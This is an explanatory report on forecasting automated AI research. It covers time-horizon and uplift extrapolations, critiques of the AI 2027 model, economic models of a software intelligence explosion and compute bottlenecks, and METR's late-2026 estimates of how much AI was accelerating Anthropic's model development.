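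*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work with 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is slightly more than five doublings, or at least 20 months at four months per doubling. Simply adding 20 months to a forecast would be wrong, because the forecast may already allow for some of the gap. Kokotajlo, for example, requires a year-long horizon on METR's tasks partly because real work is messier. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. If that finding holds up, it would affect forecasts more than a constant gap would, because a widening gap makes the doubling time wrong instead of delaying the date once.

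### When each doubling is quicker than the last

So far the doubling time has been constant, which makes growth exponential. Many forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than that. In the model behind *AI 2027*, "superexponential" growth meant that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings take *T* × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ 0.1 months.

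Suppose the 80% horizon is now two hours and the next doubling will take four months. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes ten doublings, and reaching three working years takes 11.6.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 | 28 |
| The same time | 40 | 46 |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 | 81 |

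All three rows start from the same measurement and the same current growth rate, yet they reach a one-year horizon at dates ranging from two to more than five years from now. The required horizon also matters much less in the top row, where tripling it adds only two months. Because each doubling there is shorter than the last, the total time can't exceed 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, when the projected horizon becomes infinite. The accelerating curve therefore passes every possible task length before the steady curve reaches one year.

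The December 2025 AI Futures Model had a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The range is wider than in the table because the model measures each doubling by the effective compute it takes, not the months, and assumes that computing power will grow more slowly after about 2030. If acceleration doesn't bring AC before then, the remaining doublings take longer because growth in the supply of chips is slowing.

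One argument for acceleration is that someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, while going from an hour's work to a week's requires learning to plan. It also seems natural that an AI better than people at everything could handle tasks of any length, but METR's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it counts the AI's successes without comparing them with people's, and people fail at long tasks too. A third argument is that AI will speed up the research that improves it, but forecasters usually model that separately, so including it in the curve too would count it twice.

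The data offer less support for the idea that doublings keep getting shorter. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has been faster since 2024, but it may have sped up only once. The recent doubling time was about 3.5 months in January 2026 and 3.6 in November. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the three or so doublings between those dates would have cut it to about 2.6 months. These estimates average over long periods and the latest horizons are noisy, so a gentle acceleration is still possible, but the estimates seem to fit a faster exponential better.

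### The critique of the "AI 2027" model

In 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, went through the code behind the *AI 2027* timelines and published the best-known criticism of this kind of forecasting. *AI 2027* gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It included no uncertainty in the 10% or in the starting horizon of 15 minutes.

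With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user showed this by changing the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The most likely date therefore comes mostly from the shape of the curve, since it barely changes even when the main measurement is wrong by a factor of 60 billion.

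The measurements also did not support that shape over others. titotal fitted a different accelerating curve, with the same number of adjustable parameters, to the same points. Both curves matched the past closely, but by 2030 one goes to infinity and the other reaches a few months.

The authors also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and took this as a sign of acceleration. titotal pointed out that it suggests the opposite. If older models sat unreleased for longer, companies finished them earlier than the chart shows, so the progress from old to new models took longer than it appears.

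Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about the method but accepted several points, agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and treated the 10% figure as uncertain in a revised model that June. Modellers can also defend this kind of forecast as a precise statement of their existing beliefs. That is a fair use of a model, but it gives someone who doubts that horizons will accelerate no reason to accept the date.

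The AI Futures Model, which replaced the old model, linked horizons to effective compute and let the growth factor vary between simulations. In titotal's view, the work still lacked any attempt to validate the models against real data, and METR's plain exponential had so far held up better than the accelerating curve of *AI 2027*. Kwa's range of 2028 to 2049 shows that the new model was still very sensitive to acceleration, and by August Lifland and colleagues were citing disagreement about acceleration as a reason to look for other methods.

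Kwa built a model that leaves out time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't assume an accelerating horizon curve, but its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. The case for the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on that acceleration. Forecasts of 2027 or 2028 based on time horizons depend on it much more.

### Revenue

Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

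future revenue = present revenue × 10<sup>(ECI points gained ÷ 15)</sup>

The index was gaining 15 points a year in August, so the rule gives tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecast ties revenue to capability instead of extending the revenue trend over time, so anything expected to slow AI progress, such as fewer new data centres, also slows the forecast revenue growth.

They then had to guess how much a company would be earning when it reached AC. With revenue growing tenfold a year, a company would take 12 months to reach ten times its present revenue and 24 months to reach a hundred times. But they doubted that tenfold growth would continue, and their median estimate of the current rate was 5–7x a year. At 5x, the waits become 17 and 34 months. Some slowing is hard to avoid, because a company that earned $10 billion a year in early 2026 and kept growing tenfold annually would be earning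 $10 trillion a year by early 2029.

Revenue reflects whether customers find an AI's work useful enough to pay for, which a benchmark can't show. But it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than for other purposes. AC also concerns what happens inside a company, so a developer that kept its best coding system for its own research could reach AC before earning any revenue from it. A developer that found millions of new customers for an existing chatbot would seem to get closer to AC without improving its AI.

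### Uplift

Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to coding uplift. They extrapolated uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. If uplift minus 1 doubles repeatedly from 0.04, uplift goes from 1.04x to 1.08x, 1.16x, 1.32x, 1.64x and 2.28x. The effect can therefore go largely unnoticed for many doublings before a few more transform the work.

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so AC arrives around May 2028. The rest of the table changes one input at a time.

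| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC at 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The uplift at AC affects the date least, although it seems the most speculative input. The full AI Futures Model produces a figure of 32x at median settings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought the true value was a little lower, but the choice of value changes the date by less than four months. By contrast, forecasters using time horizons had chosen required levels that differed by a factor of 80.

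Present uplift affects the arrival date more when it is small, because each halving of the excess over 1x delays the date by another five months. The lowest value, 1.04x, comes from a METR study published in February, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound. Anyone who trusts that value should also start the extrapolation in February, which makes the arrival date six months earlier, in late 2029.

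Every month added to the doubling time delays AC by 4.25 months, and the doubling time is the input with the weakest evidence. The uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. But Claude Mythos Preview, the new model at the time of the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Lifland and colleagues therefore used the time the trend would have needed to reach that model's level, about a year, instead of seven months, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, had a sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

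Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. This doesn't affect the doubling time if they always inflate the excess over 1x by the same factor, but Kokotajlo's starting point suggests that the factor changed. He put uplift at 2x in August, while staff had reported 4x in April, so by his estimate they had inflated the excess at least threefold. If their earlier answer of 1.25x was accurate, the actual excess grew from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings in about a year. The doubling time is then about six months, and AC arrives near the end of 2028.

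In the full model, unlike this simple sum, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. The model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% some tasks would always need people. Kwa points out that the default ceiling of 105% seems somewhat arbitrary.

Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August forecasts, thought the trend could slow instead. Uplift depends on whether people can trust an AI's judgement as well as on its technical skill. If skill improves faster than judgement, engineers will spend more of their time checking the AI's work. METR's results on judgement tasks give this concern some empirical support. For now the trend looks intact. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated a newer series of self-reported uplift and got mid-2028 for the Superhuman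 AI Researcher, a harder milestone than AC.

### Do three similar dates confirm one another?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date for AC, even though he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* gave a fourth estimate, mid-2027, which led Kokotajlo to move his median one month earlier.

Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are unrelated. Suppose three methods are each typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by 12 ÷ √3, or about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will still typically be wrong by about 11 months, only about a month better than a single method.

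These estimates are probably highly correlated. All three methods use the same forecast of effective compute, so if that forecast is too fast, all three dates are too early. Two of the methods also require choosing a horizon or a revenue figure as the required level. Nobody can observe that level, and reasonable choices could shift the date by a year or more. Kokotajlo had been thinking about AI timelines for years, and a one-year horizon may have felt right to him because it fitted the future he already expected, even if he never calculated the date it implied. The fourth estimate also overlaps with the others because it involves grading uplift and revenue, among other quantities.

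The three forecasters had the same methods and published data, but their medians for AC differed by up to 26 months. Some of that spread comes from adjustments they made afterwards, such as Lifland's allowance for unknown errors. Still, the choice of forecaster made much more difference than the choice of method, which barely changed Kokotajlo's date. A stronger test would give each method to a different person, who would choose its inputs without seeing the others' dates.

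## How do models represent AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, forecasts have to account for a possible feedback loop. Better AI does more research labour, which combines with compute for experiments to produce better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better AI. Models of this loop differ mainly in the gain or loss assumed at each step.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI can add research labour. Better technology lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies help less if some tasks still need people. For example, a million copies of a system that writes code but can't judge results would leave all the judging to human staff.

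The loop also needs chips to run the AI researchers, test ideas and train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of chips for any of these uses could weaken the loop, as could a shortage of data or human labour. Many modellers hold the supply of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

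### Combining labour and compute

Let *L* be research labour, *K* experiment compute and *R* the research effort they produce together. The simplest formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for factories and whole economies:

*R* = *L*<sup>*α*</sup> × *K*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

The exponent *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to compute. If *α* is 0.5, a company with 100 times the labour and the same chips gets 10 times the research effort. Returns diminish, but enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

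The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function adds a number, *ρ*, for how easily one input can replace the other:

*R* = (*α* × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*) × *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

As *ρ* approaches zero, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. If *ρ* is negative, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, *σ* = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

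The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, with *α* at 0.5.

| Growth in labour | *ρ* = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | *ρ* = −0.15 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 23 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 46 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 102 | 32 | 5.7 |

The choice of *ρ* therefore makes a modest difference while AI is taking over research, and an enormous one afterwards.

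### When does progress accelerate?

More research effort doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Most models use a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. If *S* is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of compute, then

growth rate of *S* = constant × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *λ* is the return to research effort, which is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

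Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, illustrate the effect of *λ* with AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. With *α* at 0.5, the faster thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or 5.5. With *λ* at 0.6, the extra copies multiply it by only 30<sup>0.5 × 0.6</sup>, or 2.8, because they interfere with each other's work. So 900 times as much labour makes progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden used a median speed-up of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

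Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the labour that the same chips can supply. If research effort depends only on labour, *R* is proportional to *S*, and the growth law becomes

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

Each doubling of *S* then takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. Modellers summarise this with the ratio *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, and progress at fixed compute accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Suppose *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

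| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 5.8 months | About a week |
| 1 | The same time | 10 months | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 20 months | 4 months |

In the top row, software would become infinitely efficient before the end of the eighth month. Since that can't happen, modellers cap its efficiency. Davidson and Houlden put the cap between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times the efficiency of the first AI that fully automates research, and they make *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches it.

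The acceleration is probably gentler than in this table. With *β* at 1, an *r* of 1.2 requires a *λ* of 1.2, so doubling research effort would more than double the pace, whereas duplicated work would make the pace less than double. If experiment compute is fixed in a Cobb-Douglas function, labour counts only to the power *α*, and *r* becomes *αλ* ÷ *β*. Davidson and Houlden's median values still give an *r* of 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last.

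Most of the speed in their typical case therefore comes from the jump when AI takes over the research. If software progress became eight times as fast for a year, that year would produce eight years' worth of software progress. They assume software has driven half of recent AI progress, so this would equal four years of overall progress. Across all their simulations, they found about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

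### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from history by measuring how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of cumulative research input. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change and how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates an *r* of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15 and so a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. Because tests use computing power as well as people's time, this isn't a clean measure of the return to labour.

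Epoch AI also examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four median estimates of *r* were above 1, but none clearly so, and each relied on a single average growth rate. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are about 0.25 to 0.32. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, but its *r* may not be above 1.

Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusted it for the situation they were modelling.

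| Adjustment | Multiply by | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software improves up to 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

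They then allowed *r* to be up to three times higher or lower, from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal proportional steps. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, hence their estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. That estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without the factor of 2 for more capable AI, which they based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, the median *r* would be 0.6 and the chance of acceleration about 27%.

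A later estimate from Epoch AI was less favourable. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025 to measure research inputs. In continuously compounded rates, compute spending grew at 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, because that was roughly its share of research spending. So

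*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

In a software intelligence explosion, compute stops growing and only labour, which has a third of the weight, still contributes, so *r* falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill concluded that all their estimates, including those based on counts of published papers, should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

Davidson and Houlden cut *r* by only a quarter for the same reason. They argued that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. They also argued that companies haven't been able to run more of these experiments over time, because the training runs have grown too. If they had used Ho and Whitfill's factor of three, their median would have been about 0.5, with roughly a one-in-five chance of acceleration. So whether software alone can sustain an explosion depends largely on how much experiments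 matter.

The data can't settle this yet. Ho and Whitfill's measure of inputs leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true *r* may be higher. They also warned that the Jones law was designed for economies growing by a few percent a year and sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. They proposed experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

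### Would experiment compute become the bottleneck?

Epoch AI made the best-known argument that compute would limit the speedup. It had no measurement of *ρ* for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing, where *σ* is about 0.7 and *ρ* about −0.4. With equal weights, no number of AI researchers could then make software progress more than about six times as fast as today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing is a poor guide, because studies of it typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude.

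These studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. AI companies might also shift to research that needs fewer large experiments. Only one such approach has to work, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise the research in days or weeks.

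Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If labour and compute have equal weight, a *ρ* of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32 times today's pace. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the ceiling falls to 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6 times. A *ρ* within Forethought's most likely range can therefore imply a ceiling below its plausible minimum of 10. Forethought based its view of the ceiling on thinking through what abundant AI labour could do and on talking to researchers, which is reasonable evidence but not a measurement.

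Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* directly. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. They tested this using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their two versions of the test gave opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, *σ* was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted the near-frontier experiments that the compute could run, *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment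 became more expensive.

In the notation used above, Whitfill and Wu found that an explosion at fixed compute requires the following:

| Labour and compute are | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (*σ* above 1) | *λ* > *β* |
| In between (*σ* = 1, Cobb-Douglas) | *αλ* > *β* |
| Complements (*σ* below 1) | *β* < 0 |

A negative *β* means that ideas become easier to find as software improves. If that were true, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative *β* fairly implausible.

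Neither of their estimates is reliable. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. At 0.89, labour and compute are only just complements, and with equal weights on the two, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace.

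The table also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed both to run an experiment and to run an AI researcher, then doubling *S* doubles both inputs. Research effort then doubles too, whatever the value of *ρ*, and the condition is again *λ* > *β*, even if the inputs are strong complements. But this fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because the same improvements also advance the frontier. The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments show what will work at full scale.

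Forethought has some historical evidence that is hard to reconcile with a *σ* near zero. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck that appears only when labour grows a thousandfold.

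More recent evidence also counts only against the extreme view. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) noted that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold without faster growth in training compute. Unless something other than AI explains the speedup, extra research labour must help somewhat. But the same evidence is consistent with progress reaching a ceiling at several times today's pace. Davidson also thinks some algorithms may work only at larger scales of compute, in which case a company with fixed hardware would never discover them. He still called compute bottlenecks "very plausible". In 2025 Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

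### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project takes a middle position on compute. Its median *ρ* between labour and compute is −0.15, which makes them slight complements. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, its model splits research labour into coding and research taste, which compute limits in different ways.

The first stage lasts until the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. The model estimates that date by extending a trend such as time horizons, then moves it earlier to account for AI's help with research. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but they still have to run on a limited number of chips. Further gains in coding speed therefore matter less as AI takes over more of the coding.

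In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The stage is short if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, if its taste improves quickly, and if automated coding speeds up research a lot. Better taste lets a company learn more from each experiment, which eases the compute bottleneck. In August 2026 Lifland raised his median estimate of the best researcher's advantage in taste over the median researcher from 3.7x to 4x. He also expected AI's taste to improve faster than he had before. The AI Futures Project based these changes on a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research.

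The third stage is a possible explosion. Improving taste makes each experiment more valuable, while the remaining ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no new chips and no better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". The condition resembles *r* > 1 in simpler models, except that the acceleration comes from better judgement rather than extra copies. If ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves, progress slows and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 26% of runs went from AC to superintelligence in less than a year.

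Taste may be the better quantity to model, because mediocre researchers can waste compute however many of them there are. But it is harder to measure than efficiency, which researchers can estimate by comparing how much compute successive algorithms need for the same result. The stage of the model with the most dramatic consequences therefore relies on some of its weakest data. Kokotajlo said in December that he trusted the model less for the speed of takeoff than for the date of AC, and that he didn't trust it much for either.

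Until August 2026, the model also let AI researchers benefit from a new algorithm as soon as it was discovered. But many improvements take effect only when a company trains a new AI system with them. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every month and a training run takes three months, then by the end of the run the best known algorithms are eight times as efficient as the ones used to train the new system. This delay matters little at today's pace, but it could matter a lot in an intelligence explosion. The updated model simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

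A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of training a more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a version of their model and reached the same broad conclusions. The need to retrain would probably limit how sudden an intelligence explosion could be, but not prevent one.

The AI Futures Project then used METR's November report to test its model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7x by November 2026. The median date for SAR in these simulations was February 2027. A simpler calculation that extended the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027.

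The February date should be treated with caution because few simulations had reached that speedup by November, so the filter leaves a small set with unusual combinations of settings. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model failed to predict the speedup because of a flaw in its structure, selecting the runs that match would not fix the flaw. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup to be only 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later.

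### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has no stages. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work, and AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks involved:

growth rate of *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))<sup>*α*</sup> × *C*<sup>*ζ*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*β*</sup>

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *ζ* is the exponent on compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of them, people can put twice as much effort into each of the rest. At 90% automation they can put in 10 times as much, and at 99%, 100 times as much. The fraction of tasks that AI can do, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it.

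Kwa set the ranges for his inputs by drawing on other models and informally asking people. He assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the work in January 2026, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation would require about 4 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa's median of 2032 for 99% automation is later than the AI Futures Model's fast scenarios because he left out accelerating time horizons, deliberately ruled out complete automation, and assumed that AI's work on one task can't make up at all for a shortage of human work on another. He also left out the point at which superhuman taste begins to drive progress by itself, so his model can't show an explosion like the one in the third stage. However, he used a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and compute, which has no ceiling, and this makes his forecast earlier.

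That last choice changed little. In runs that reached 99% automation around 2034, compute per human or AI worker stayed about the same as today because the chip supply kept growing. Labour grew much faster than compute only in the fastest runs. The compute bottleneck therefore matters less for forecasting when AI will automate research than for forecasting what happens next, especially if the chip supply stops growing.

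Research output responds slowly to automation in Kwa's model because the exponent on labour, *α*, is small, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in his ranges. At 0.2, automating 99% of the work multiplies output by only 100<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 2.5. Most of the growth comes from compute, and output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most runs. Kwa found that the date moved past 2036 only if automation was slow and ideas quickly became harder to find. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

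Kwa estimated his date in February, and METR's later findings are hard to fit into his model. With *α* at 0.2, AI would have to automate 93% of the work, multiplying labour about 14-fold, to make software progress 1.7 times as fast. Even at the top of his range for *α*, it would have to automate 78%. Either AI was doing far more of Anthropic's research in November than Kwa had assumed for January, or extra labour matters more than his model allows, or the estimate of 1.7x is too high.

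## How much was AI speeding up AI research by late 2026?

The best early experiment on this question found that AI made programmers slower. Between February and June 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The developers took about 20% longer with AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). They believed it had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

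METR started a larger follow-up that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI had probably helped those developers most, so their absence makes AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The 1.04x uplift that Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound comes from this study.

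Surveys avoid the refusals but depend on people's impressions. In a survey from May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR expects speed to rise more than value. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that their uplift in March 2025 was 1.3x, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among other developers at the time.

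By November, METR was testing a study design that gives every participant an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. That is a large gain between two models, but the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result. It also can't show how either model compares with no AI.

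### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In July, Kwa (2026) calculated what the 8x figure implied for researchers' total output. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped only with coding. He combined code and other work in a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives an uplift of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83x.

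Kwa's estimate of the speedup is similar whether coding and other research work are strong complements (2.75x) or close substitutes (3.07x). If they are strong complements, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. AI must then have made coding at least 23 times as fast for total code output to rise eightfold, and researchers would have gained a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers would now code almost all day, so an eightfold rise needs only about 4 times as much code per hour.

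The bigger problem is that eight times as many lines may not contain eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing eight by 1.8 would leave 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2x. Researchers may also produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Someone at METR, for example, redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa's final estimate was an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

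### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November report, METR instead began by estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to work out how much of the improvement AI had caused.

METR spent just over 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

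Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| METR's analysis of AECI | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
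|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8x |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. The figure is lower with all developers' models, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

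The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the public models alone could still support an argument for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x.

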